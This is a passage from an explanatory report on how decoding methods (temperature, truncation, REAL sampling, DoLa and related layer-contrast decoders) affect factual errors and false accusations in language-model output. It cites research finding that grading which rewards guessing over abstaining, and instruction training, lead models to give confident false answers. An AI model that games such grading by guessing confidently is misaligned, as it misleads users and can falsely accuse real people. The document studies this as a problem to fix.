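Factual-nucleus sampling uses a token's position as a stand-in for risk. A more direct signal would be the model's uncertainty, which entropy measures:

H = −Σ_i p_i × ln(p_i)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. For the engineer's five possible birthplaces it is about 1.42, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five options. Entropy is also high at the start of a new sentence in a biography, because the sentence can legitimately begin in many ways. Tightening the cut-off whenever entropy is high would therefore make the text duller at these points without making it more accurate.

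Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *REAL Sampling*, try to tell these cases apart by comparing models of different sizes. Larger models usually have lower entropy. If entropy falls steeply as models grow, the uncertainty probably comes from missing knowledge, as with a birthplace. If it hardly changes, several continuations are probably acceptable. Chang and colleagues extend the trend to an imaginary model of infinite size and call the difference between the real model's entropy and this limit the residual entropy, d. The cut-off for top-p is then:

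p = exp(−d / τ)

The setting τ controls how strict the decoder is. If an infinitely large model would be certain of the engineer's birthplace, d is 1.42. With τ = 1, the cut-off is then 0.24 and only Leeds remains. At the start of a new sentence, the entropy might also be 1.42 but d only 0.1, so the cut-off is 0.90 and nearly all the options remain.

Running a family of models for every token would be far too slow, so Chang and colleagues trained a small model, with 70 million parameters, to predict the trend from the preceding text. The small model can't predict the engineer's birthplace, but it can learn that a name is about to appear and that names usually have one right answer. Using it added about 11% to the time needed to generate an answer.

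In automatic tests on the prompts from Lee and colleagues, REAL sampling with a 6.9-billion-parameter model made fewer errors than top-p at every level of diversity. It produced more accurate text than greedy decoding and more varied text than top-p at 0.5 only when combined with contrastive decoding, a separate method that favours tokens a large model rates much more highly than a small one does.

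Human judges saw a smaller benefit. They compared continuations of 100 prompts for factual accuracy and preferred REAL sampling to top-p at 0.6 in 26% of comparisons and top-p in 20.5%, with the rest tied. That difference could easily be due to chance. REAL sampling combined with contrastive decoding did better, winning 35.5% and losing 21.5%. REAL sampling alone clearly won on overall quality, so it may be more useful for producing better text at a given level of accuracy than for preventing false claims.

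Chang and colleagues also prove that, with τ = 1, their cut-off excludes every false token if the estimate of d is exact and the model's top-ranked tokens are correct. The second condition rules out the hardest case, in which the model ranks a wrong answer first.

### Temperature tests on newer models

Most of the experiments so far used models that only continue a text. Current chatbots are further trained to follow instructions and answer questions, and their results look different. Many of them make mistakes at nearly the same rate at any temperature from 0 to about 1.

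*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to facts about people, with 1,094 questions about little-documented details on which sources disagree, including Mother Teresa's date of birth. Four recent open models, with up to about 120 billion parameters, answered from memory at temperatures of 0 and 1. The lower temperature reduced the share of failed answers by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points for three models and raised it by 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B. The test has two limitations here. It counts "I don't know" as a failure, just like a false date, so a small change in the total could hide a larger change in fabrication. Three of the four models also kept their usual truncation at both temperatures, so the least likely tokens had already been removed.

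The pattern is similar when models answer from documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), a temperature of 0 was the most accurate setting in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware tested. With shorter documents, the best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 percentage points, although the difference reached 7 to 9 points for a few models. The best and worst models were more than 70 points apart, so a developer would usually gain much more by changing the model. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports stable scores up to a temperature of 1 for most models. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose score for similarity to the reference answers fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

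Raising the temperature can make a model's wrong answers more varied without making them more frequent. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested one model on forecasting questions and found that about 37% of its answers were correct at every temperature up to roughly 1.6. Over the full range of temperatures, from 0.2 to 2, agreement between repeated answers to the same question fell from 66% to 30%.

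Greedy decoding can make answers about one person less accurate without changing average accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct birthplace a probability of 0.6 for an engineer and 0.4 for an architect, with the remaining probability in each case going to a single wrong town. Plain sampling is right half the time on average. Greedy decoding is also right half the time, but it is always right about the engineer and always wrong about the architect.

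High enough temperatures do make models less accurate. *HalluDial* (2024), a test of factual errors in conversations, found that the error rate stayed fairly stable at low temperatures and then rose suddenly. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, looked for the point where this happens in 13 open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The models answered school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On the multiple-choice questions, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10.

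The six fragile models increasingly rambled until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, but they did not give more wrong answers. In a blind check of a sample of these responses from Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.3, all were degenerate text. If biographies fail in the same way, very high temperatures may produce gibberish that readers can recognise rather than believable false accusations. An automatic scorer might still find "claims" in the gibberish, just as the scoring program in the mathematics test counted stray numbers in incoherent text as wrong answers.

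In La Rosa's results, every truncation method improved the fragile models at a temperature of 1.3, and the best one brought each model back to within six points of its accuracy at 0.7. At 0.7 and 1.0, where most default settings lie, no method clearly improved on plain sampling for the robust models. The largest measured gain was 3.3 points, although the test was small enough that the true gain could be as high as 9. Several earlier papers reported that truncation makes models more accurate, but they tested it at temperatures of 1.5 to 3, which few products use.

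*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), however, reports that accuracy on factual questions fell steadily with temperature in every model, with losses of more than 60% for some small ones. But the test included only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so accuracy was almost bound to fall. It left out every question where the model's preferred answer was wrong and random sampling might have helped. The result does show that randomness can make a model miss a question it would otherwise get right, and that GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were less prone to this than smaller models.

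*Grounded Optimization* (2026), one of the few studies to use personal documents, had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite them at different temperatures. The lowest temperature did not produce the fewest detected errors, but the counts varied so much from document to document that the differences between temperatures may be due to chance.

The decoder mattered a lot in 2022 and little in the newer tests, probably partly because newer models spread their probability less widely. If one token already has a probability of 0.99, lowering the temperature can change at most one answer in a hundred. The tasks also differ, because a short question may depend on a single token while a biography depends on dozens. With a 1% chance of error at each of 30 places, 26% of biographies would contain at least one error. None of the newer temperature tests asked for biographies, so temperature could have a larger effect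 on them than the question-answering results suggest.

Rare accusations are even harder to detect in such tests. Suppose that at some point in an answer, a false conviction has a 1% probability and the harmless alternative has 99%. A temperature of 0.5 would reduce the 1% to about 0.01%. Among 10,000 readers, about one would see the false conviction instead of 100. In a test like the one by Pan and colleagues, the same improvement would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point, no more than the differences they found between temperatures. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost flat while a lower temperature removes most of the unlikely accusations. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, since these experiments did not count accusations.

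### What a stricter decoder gives up

A stricter decoder discards good continuations along with bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied how much is lost across 14 language models. In one experiment, they took a model's ranked list of possible next tokens, completed the text from each one and had an AI judge decide whether the result was valid, meaning grammatical and sensible. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the list, so no cut-off could keep all the valid ones and exclude all the invalid ones.

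If a rule keeps only the top of the list, a strict cut-off therefore discards many valid continuations, and a loose one lets in invalid ones. Larger models were only slightly better. When 80% of the retained tokens had to be valid, the cut-off discarded most of the valid alternatives even for the larger models.

The losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cut-off preserves 90% of the valid continuations at each of 30 steps, only 0.9^30, or about 4%, of the valid texts remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that the share of valid texts that remain possible shrinks exponentially with the number of steps where valid and invalid tokens overlap.

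They also measured what a perfect filter could achieve. At the first two positions only, they kept exactly the tokens the judge had marked as valid, whatever their rank. The resulting texts scored 0.40 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for the best top-p setting. The scores varied widely between prompts, but they suggest that the models can produce good alternatives that ordinary cut-offs exclude.

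In other tasks, the ranking was fine but the cut-off was in the wrong place. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a random US state, it ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones. A cut-off set to the number of valid tokens at each step worked perfectly, whereas top-k, top-p and min-p did not. This supports the idea behind REAL sampling, that the cut-off should change from one token to the next. But changing the cut-off can't fix the mixed rankings seen elsewhere, because no cut-off can keep a valid token and exclude an invalid one ranked above it.

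These experiments judged whether a text made sense, not whether it was true, and the trade-off is different for a biography. A person has only one correct birthplace, so a strict cut-off can remove the other towns without losing anything of value, provided the correct one is ranked first. The cut-off does reduce variety in choices that have several good answers, such as which of the engineer's bridges to mention or how to begin a sentence. A reader who asks for one biography won't notice this, but a novelist who asks for ten character sketches will find them too similar.

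Repetition within a single answer is a more serious problem, because every reader sees it. It may be less severe in current chatbots than in the models Massarelli and colleagues used. Ivgi and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally repeated themselves less than the same models without that training, even under greedy decoding. But the instruction-trained models also invented more false statements on average.

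## Errors that are the model's first choice

Lowering the temperature nearly eliminates false accusations that the model is unlikely to generate, but it makes a false claim more frequent when that claim is the model's most probable answer. Whether a stricter decoder protects someone therefore depends on both how often the model makes errors about that person and whether those errors are its most probable answers.

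An error is scattered if the false answer changes from sample to sample, such as a different wrong birthday each time, and rigid if the model keeps repeating the same false answer. A test that collects one answer per question cannot tell them apart. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) argues that they do different kinds of harm, since inconsistent answers confuse people and erode trust, while consistent ones spread misinformation. In the paper's example, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a pregnant patient. When the researchers shuffled the options, the base version changed its answer, but the version trained to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. A reader who checks a rigid accusation by asking again will get the same answer and may take it as confirmation.

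### Why temperature treats them differently

Suppose a user asks what crime the invented engineer was convicted of. She has no convictions, so the best answer is an abstention, such as "I have no record of a conviction." In case A, the model gives the abstention a probability of 0.30 and each of fourteen false accusations 0.05. In case B, the abstention still has a probability of 0.30, but a false accusation of fraud has 0.40 and six other false accusations have 0.05 each. Assume for now that the first token determines the whole answer.

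Plain sampling accuses her in 70% of answers in both cases. At a temperature of 0.5, the shares of false answers are:

Case A: (14 × 0.05²) / (0.30² + 14 × 0.05²) = 0.035 / 0.125 = 28%

Case B: (0.40² + 6 × 0.05²) / (0.30² + 0.40² + 6 × 0.05²) = 0.175 / 0.265 = 66%

Other settings widen the gap:

| Decoder | Case A, any accusation | Case B, any accusation | Case B, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 70% | 70% | 40% |
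| Temperature 0.5 | 28% | 66% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 1% | 76% | 76% |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.3 | 0 | 57% | 57% |

In case B, lowering the temperature makes the fraud accusation more common throughout. The total still falls slightly at first, because the six unlikely accusations decline faster than the fraud accusation grows. It reaches a minimum of just under 66% at a temperature of about 0.57, then rises to 100% as the temperature falls further. Min-p also removes the unlikely accusations but leaves the fraud accusation more likely than the abstention.

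As the temperature approaches zero, the false share approaches 0 if the most probable answer is harmless (correct or an abstention) and 1 if it is false. In between, a small reduction in temperature lowers the false share exactly when

average of ln(p) over false answers < average of ln(p) over harmless answers

Here p is an answer's original probability, and each average weights the answers by their probabilities at the current temperature. In case A, the false average is −3.00 and the true average is −1.20 at every temperature, so cooling always helps. In case B, they are −1.81 and −1.20 at a temperature of 1, so cooling helps a little at first. By a temperature of 0.5, the false average has risen to −1.09, and further cooling makes false answers more likely.

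A developer cannot check this condition without knowing which answers are false. An average error rate can also hide it, as with the engineer's and the architect's birthplaces. With equal numbers of people in each case, greedy decoding would cut false accusations from 70% to 50%, but half of the people would then be falsely accused every time.

### When the answer is longer than one token

The calculation changes when an answer has several tokens, because temperature and greedy decoding act on each token in turn, not on whole answers. Suppose that every accusation in case A begins with "She" and the abstention begins with "I". The abstention is still the most probable whole answer, at 0.30 against 0.05 for each accusation. But "She" has a probability of 0.70 as the first token, so greedy decoding selects it and produces an accusation. A temperature of 0.5 raises the share of accusations from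 70% to 0.70² / (0.70² + 0.30²), or 84%. Beam search with a width of two would keep both first tokens and end with the abstention.

Stricter decoding can also make abstentions less likely because they can be worded in many ways. It favours the most probable wording, which may not express the most probable meaning. If ten differently worded abstentions share the 0.30 equally, each has a probability of only 0.03, lower than any of the accusations. A temperature of 0.5 then raises the share of false answers from 70% to 80%, even if every answer starts with a different token.

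### Facts seen once and tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three answers are wrong, and because they differ from one another, this is a scattered error.

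Birthdays are difficult because no pattern predicts them. A model will have seen Einstein's many times, but an ordinary person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, prove a lower limit on the errors of a base model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. For arbitrary facts of this kind, with a probability of at least 99%,

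error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, and E is the number of possible wrong answers. δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. With s = 0.20, 364 possible wrong dates, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.9%. The bound draws on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

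The theorem predicts errors, but it doesn't explain why a single false answer would dominate. A well-calibrated model that has never seen someone's birthday should spread its probability over the calendar, giving each date about 0.3%. A false answer may dominate because the training text contains it and the model reproduces it, a possibility Kalai and colleagues also discuss.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" puts more weight on how developers grade models after the initial training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper reviews give no credit for abstaining. It proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and telling the model the value of t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses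 nine points, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns −8.5 points on average. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

Training for the usual scores could replace a harmless first choice with a false one. If it cut the probability of abstaining in case A from 0.30 to 0.04 and divided the difference among the accusations, every accusation would rank above the abstention, and a lower temperature would no longer help the engineer. The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy under such grading, but it doesn't measure how much the grading has changed any particular model. Confident falsehoods are still avoidable, because a model can abstain.

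### Confident errors after instruction training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the base version of each of five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with the version trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Both versions answered 22,267 factual questions under greedy decoding. The researchers called an error confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

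| Model | Confident errors, base version | Confident errors, trained version | Share of the trained version's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 16.5% |

The extra training multiplied confident errors by 10 to 35, although they were still a minority of all errors. The remaining errors were less certain but not necessarily easier to remove with a strict decoder, because every answer came from greedy decoding, which takes the model's first choice at each token. Ordinary sampling will rarely avoid the errors that meet the 0.95 threshold.

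Two annotators examined 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. In the part of the test that recorded Wikipedia page views, confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

The exact multiples are less reliable than the finding that confident errors increased. Another breakdown in the same paper lists 924 confident errors for the trained Qwen3-8B instead of 1,768, and would make the increase tenfold instead of 35-fold. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether the trained models were more or less accurate overall.

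Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models rather than to the chat format people normally use. Their numbers only partly support this. When they gave the trained models the bare question, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base versions. But removing the chat format eliminated nearly half of the confident errors for Mistral-7B and about five sixths for Llama-3-8B, so a developer who tests a model with bare questions could underestimate how common confident errors are in the actual product.

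The clearest evidence that training affects these errors comes from a Llama-3.1-8B model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. The entropy of the first token fell at every stage, from 3.6 to 1.9, so probability became more concentrated on one opening.

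### What repeated sampling recovers

To test whether the model would repeat its confident errors, Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The model kept producing the same false name in 68.4% of cases. It is unclear from the paper whether all ten answers had to match, so the figure is best read as a rough measure of repetition.

A further test varied the temperature for 1,000 confident errors from two of the trained models:

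| Temperature | Mistral-7B, same false answer | Mistral-7B, correct answer | Qwen3-8B, same false answer | Qwen3-8B, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

The 100% at a temperature of 0 is automatic, because greedy decoding repeats any answer, true or false. Whether an error counts as rigid therefore depends partly on the sampling settings, so calling it rigid means little without stating them. Raising the temperature makes the false name less frequent, but the model seldom gives the right one instead. It might wrongly name someone as a fraudster in fewer answers, but invent something else or write nonsense in the others.

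When the models were confidently wrong about the more obscure subjects, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen3-8B. For general trivia, the median rank was 5 or 6. Taking the model's second choice would rarely fix the error, and many of the tokens ranked just below the first were fragments of words. For questions about an obscure person, abstaining is often the best available answer.

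Huang and colleagues also tried five remedies that leave the model unchanged. They told the model to admit uncertainty, asked it to review its answer, took a vote among several samples, used DoLa (a decoder that compares the model's layers), and made the model abstain when entropy was high. No version that kept at least 97% of the correct answers removed more than about 8% of the confident errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, also failed on the rigid errors. Its score for separating right from wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the trained ones.

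The 8% limit depends on the requirement to keep 97% of correct answers. When Huang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to say "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, it dropped 74.8% of its confident errors but kept only 65.2% of its confident correct answers. That test used equal numbers of the two. In the main test, Qwen3-8B gave about three confident correct answers for every confident error, so the same instruction would remove roughly 1,300 errors and lose about 1,800 correct answers. That is a poor tradeoff for trivia, but a developer might reasonably accept it for questions about a private person's criminal record, where a false answer does much more damage than a missing one.

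The researchers conclude that the solution has to come from training, and they propose capping how strongly preference training can separate a preferred answer from a rejected one. Mistral-7B made 1,615 confident errors before this training. After eight passes through the training data, it made 2,409 without the cap and 1,559 with it, so the cap mostly prevented new confident errors instead of removing old ones.

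### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Models make some confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. When they asked the same questions in a different setting, for example after a message from a child who wanted help with a school project, the model got some of them wrong.

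The researchers measured the model's certainty in each answer and set the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above that threshold. Instruction training made certainty a worse guide to correctness. In one test, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9. This agrees with the finding by Huang and colleagues, although the two teams selected their questions and measured confidence differently.

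*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, used more natural prompts. Even an instruction to be accurate could cause an error. After "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across four groups of prompts, models erred on about 4% to 14% of the questions they had always answered correctly before. In the group designed to resemble ordinary use, 9% to 43% of these errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

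The model contains a better answer to these questions, but a stricter decoder will not necessarily find it. The wording of the prompt has already made the false answer the most probable one, and a lower temperature makes it even more probable. Simhi and colleagues found that remedies based on certainty worked well on errors in general but poorly on those the model made with high certainty, and that prompts asking the model to reflect did worst. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations did better but still missed many cases.

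Confident errors were also more likely than other errors to recur under different prompts. On one set of questions, the highly certain errors from two prompts overlapped by 26% to 41% on average, with certainty measured by probability, compared with 5% to 14% for randomly chosen errors. Even at 41%, most of the highly certain errors occurred under only one of the two prompts. A company that tests a single wording therefore cannot assume that all users will see a false accusation that appears in every sample, or that a name is safe because no accusation appears.

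### Larger models and longer answers

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. In both studies by Simhi and her colleagues, Gemma-2-27B made errors with similar certainty to the 9-billion-parameter version, and *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors repeated across samples stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which covers larger commercial models, students drew 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to each of a set of difficult science questions, at a temperature of 1. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller check on three Claude models showed the same overconfidence.

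Those questions had only four possible answers, which makes agreement easier. On mathematics problems with a thousand possible answers, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up only 46% of its samples on average. Questions about people can have very few possible answers ("Was she ever convicted?") or many ("What was she convicted of?").

The balance between scattered and rigid errors also varies between models of similar size. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, Qwen3-8B was about 70% accurate and Llama-3.1-8B about 60%. But 19% of Qwen's results were the same wrong answer in all eight samples, compared with 5% of Llama's. Rigid errors therefore made up more than half of Qwen's errors but a minority of Llama's, so a lower temperature could help Llama more even though it is less accurate overall.

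Short answers are the most serious limitation for a study of biographies. When a model only has to supply a name, the first token usually determines which name it is. In a biography, the text must first reach the subject of the person's legal troubles before an accusation can appear, and the decoder affects that step too. Suppose that 2% of the engineer's biographies reach the subject under plain sampling and that 90% of those accuse her of fraud, so 1.8% of all her biographies contain the accusation. If a single token decides each step, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of an accusation to nearly 99% once the subject comes up. But it also lowers the chance of reaching the subject to about 0.04%, so the accusation almost disappears. When a user asks directly about her convictions, the subject is already chosen, so the same setting raises the rate of false answers from 90% to nearly 99%.

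## Decoders that compare the model's layers

Temperature and truncation cannot change which token a model ranks first, so they cannot correct a rigid error. Correcting one requires information that the final next-token distribution does not contain. Some researchers look for that information inside the model, which builds the distribution layer by layer.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's original LLaMA. Each layer revises a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and the model converts the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token. Applying the same conversion to an earlier layer gives a rough set of next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there.

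*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) examined these distributions while LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The distribution hardly changed after the middle layers for words such as "was" and "the", but was still changing in the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". *DoLa* takes this as a sign that the upper layers add factual knowledge. It illustrates this with a question about the capital of Washington state. Seattle, the state's best-known city, has a high probability in every layer, while the correct answer, Olympia, gains probability only in the higher ones. A decoder that rewards late gains might therefore choose Olympia.

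### How DoLa picks a token

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", starts by choosing an early layer to compare with the final one. From a set of candidates, it takes the layer whose distribution differs most from the final distribution, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(q_N, q_j) = H((q_N + q_j) / 2) − (H(q_N) + H(q_j)) / 2

H is entropy, q_N is the final layer's distribution and q_j is the distribution at layer j. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. DoLa chooses a layer again for every token, but the researchers fix the set of candidate layers in advance based on validation performance, for example the upper half of the stack.

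Next, DoLa applies min-p truncation to the final distribution, usually with a fraction of 0.1. Each remaining token x gets the score

F(x) = ln(q_N(x) / q_M(x))

where M is the chosen early layer. Turning these scores back into probabilities makes each token's new probability proportional to the ratio q_N(x) / q_M(x).

Suppose the invented engineer was born in York, and only three towns are possible:

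| Town | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final layer | Final ÷ layer 16 | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.800 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 21% |
| York | 0.195 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 2.36 | 79% |
| Derby | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 8.00 | 0 |

The divergence from the final layer is 0.053 for layer 16 and 0.002 for layer 24, so DoLa uses layer 16. The cut-off is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, which removes Derby. Without the cut-off, Derby would win because its very small probability at layer 16 gives it the largest ratio. York has the larger ratio of the remaining two, so DoLa outputs York, whereas greedy decoding would output Leeds.

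If the engineer was really born in Leeds, DoLa would replace a correct answer with a false one, given the same numbers. DoLa favors words whose probability rises in the later layers, and a false association learned from the training text may also raise a word's probability there. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct misinformation the model acquired in training.

The cut-off also prevents DoLa from correcting the most confident errors. When the top token has a probability above about 0.91, the others share less than 0.09, so they all fall below the cut-off and DoLa cannot promote any of them. This may help explain why DoLa left most of the confident errors in place when Huang and colleagues tried it, since those errors had an average token probability of at least 0.95.

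### Fewer abstentions

The best-known evidence for DoLa comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. A judge marks each answer as truthful or not and as informative or not. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. On the measure that combines both, DoLa raised the scores of four LLaMA models by 12 to 17 points. Splitting the result into abstentions and false answers gives a less uniform picture:

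| Model | Abstentions, greedy | Abstentions, DoLa | False answers, greedy | False answers, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2.9% | 0.6% | 69.6% | 57.9% |
| LLaMA-13B | 6.7% | 2.1% | 61.2% | 51.2% |
| LLaMA-33B | 38.1% | 8.2% | 37.5% | 43.6% |
| LLaMA-65B | 19.1% | 4.8% | 49.8% | 45.7% |

With DoLa, three models gave fewer false answers, but the 33-billion-parameter model gave more. Its combined score still rose the most because it abstained much less often. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment under greedy decoding, but with DoLa it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked false.

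That may be an acceptable trade for questions about shoes, but if a user asks what crime an innocent person committed, abstaining is one of the few good answers. A decoder that reduces abstentions could therefore cause real harm. TruthfulQA cannot measure this risk because its combined score rewards a model for saying more.

### Results on other models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa mainly on the original LLaMA family. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models from seven families, after searching for the best settings for each. On one measure, the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers in TruthfulQA, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B from 0.41 to 0.52 and Pythia-6.9B from 0.37 to 0.52. None of the other eight models gained more than 0.01, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46. Pythia did slightly worse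 with DoLa on a separate test of choosing the accurate continuation of a news story.

Even the LLaMA gain was smaller than the original paper reported. Chuang and colleagues had measured 0.64 instead of 0.52 because they added up the raw scores F without first turning them into probabilities, so an answer's total could depend partly on its length.

Da Silva and colleagues then checked DoLa's premise. In the models they plotted, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers were both low in the early layers and began to rise at the same layer. If that is typical, an early layer contains little information about which answer is true. Their results are strong evidence against DoLa as a general remedy, although multiple-choice tests do not show how it changes free text such as a biography.

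*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports another weakness of DoLa, found in Llama-3.1-8B. On 1,000 trivia questions, the early layer's distribution had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. The maximum possible with this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the early distribution was almost flat. Dividing by a flat distribution leaves the proportions between tokens unchanged, so DoLa then does little more than remove low-probability tokens.

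Flat early layers cannot be the whole explanation, because DoLa did change this model's answers on TruthfulQA. With DoLa, the share of informative answers rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, and the share of false answers rose from 11.1% to 20.9%. The early layers may be less flat on those questions. DoLa also normally comes with a penalty on repeated words, which could account for part of the change.

PruneCD contrasts the full model with a copy that is missing some layers, instead of with an early layer. The researchers choose which layers to leave out by removing one at a time and noting which removals hurt TruthfulQA scores most. The decoder then favours tokens that the full model rates much more highly than the copy does. The copy's distribution is far more useful for comparison because, on average, it shares 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model, while the early layer shares fewer than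 one.

PruneCD reduced the false answers of Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA from 11.1% to 7.2% and raised its informative answers to 85.2%. However, Yu and colleagues chose the layers using questions from the same test, and the gains on two other sets of factual questions were tiny. Exact matches rose from 67.0% to 67.5% on the trivia set TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 37.6% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose more, from 77.2% to 81.4%. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, gave more false answers on TruthfulQA with PruneCD. Yu and colleagues did not test biographies.

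*LayerCake* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) creates the weaker version differently, by blocking the model's attention to punctuation in early layers and to content words in middle ones. In the paper's example, this changes the model's answer for Japan's most popular sport from baseball to sumo, and the decoder then lowers sumo's score.

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) defend DoLa more directly in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. They keep the ratio but choose the early layer by its attention, meaning the weights it places on earlier words. One of their rules picks the layer with the most concentrated attention. On LLaMA-7B, this raised the share of probability on true answers to 62.8%, from 56.5% with ordinary DoLa. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, no new rule beat DoLa by more than half a percentage point on that measure.

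Sakai and colleagues also report that ordinary DoLa raised the Mistral-7B score from 48.0% to 56.3%, whereas Da Silva and colleagues found no change for the same model. The two teams may have scored the answers differently, since Sakai and colleagues follow the original DoLa protocol. Until someone scores the same outputs with both methods, Sakai and colleagues' result is not convincing evidence against the replication.

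### SLED, END and ActLCD

Other decoders use more than a single early layer. *SLED* (2024) compares the final scores with those from the earlier layers, estimates which token the model's stored knowledge supports, and moves the final scores slightly toward that estimate. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, give the example of British Columbia's capital, where the method raises the probability of Victoria and lowers that of the better-known Vancouver. They report accuracy gains of up to 16% on two difficult tests, but leave long-form writing to future work.

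*Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents END, a method that evaluates each candidate token separately. END records the token's probability in a range of middle and upper layers, rescales these values to add up to one, and calculates their entropy, E. It then multiplies the token's final probability by e^(−λE), where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. With four layers and λ = 1, a token that was equally probable in all four keeps a quarter of its weight, while a token that appeared only in the last layer keeps all of it.

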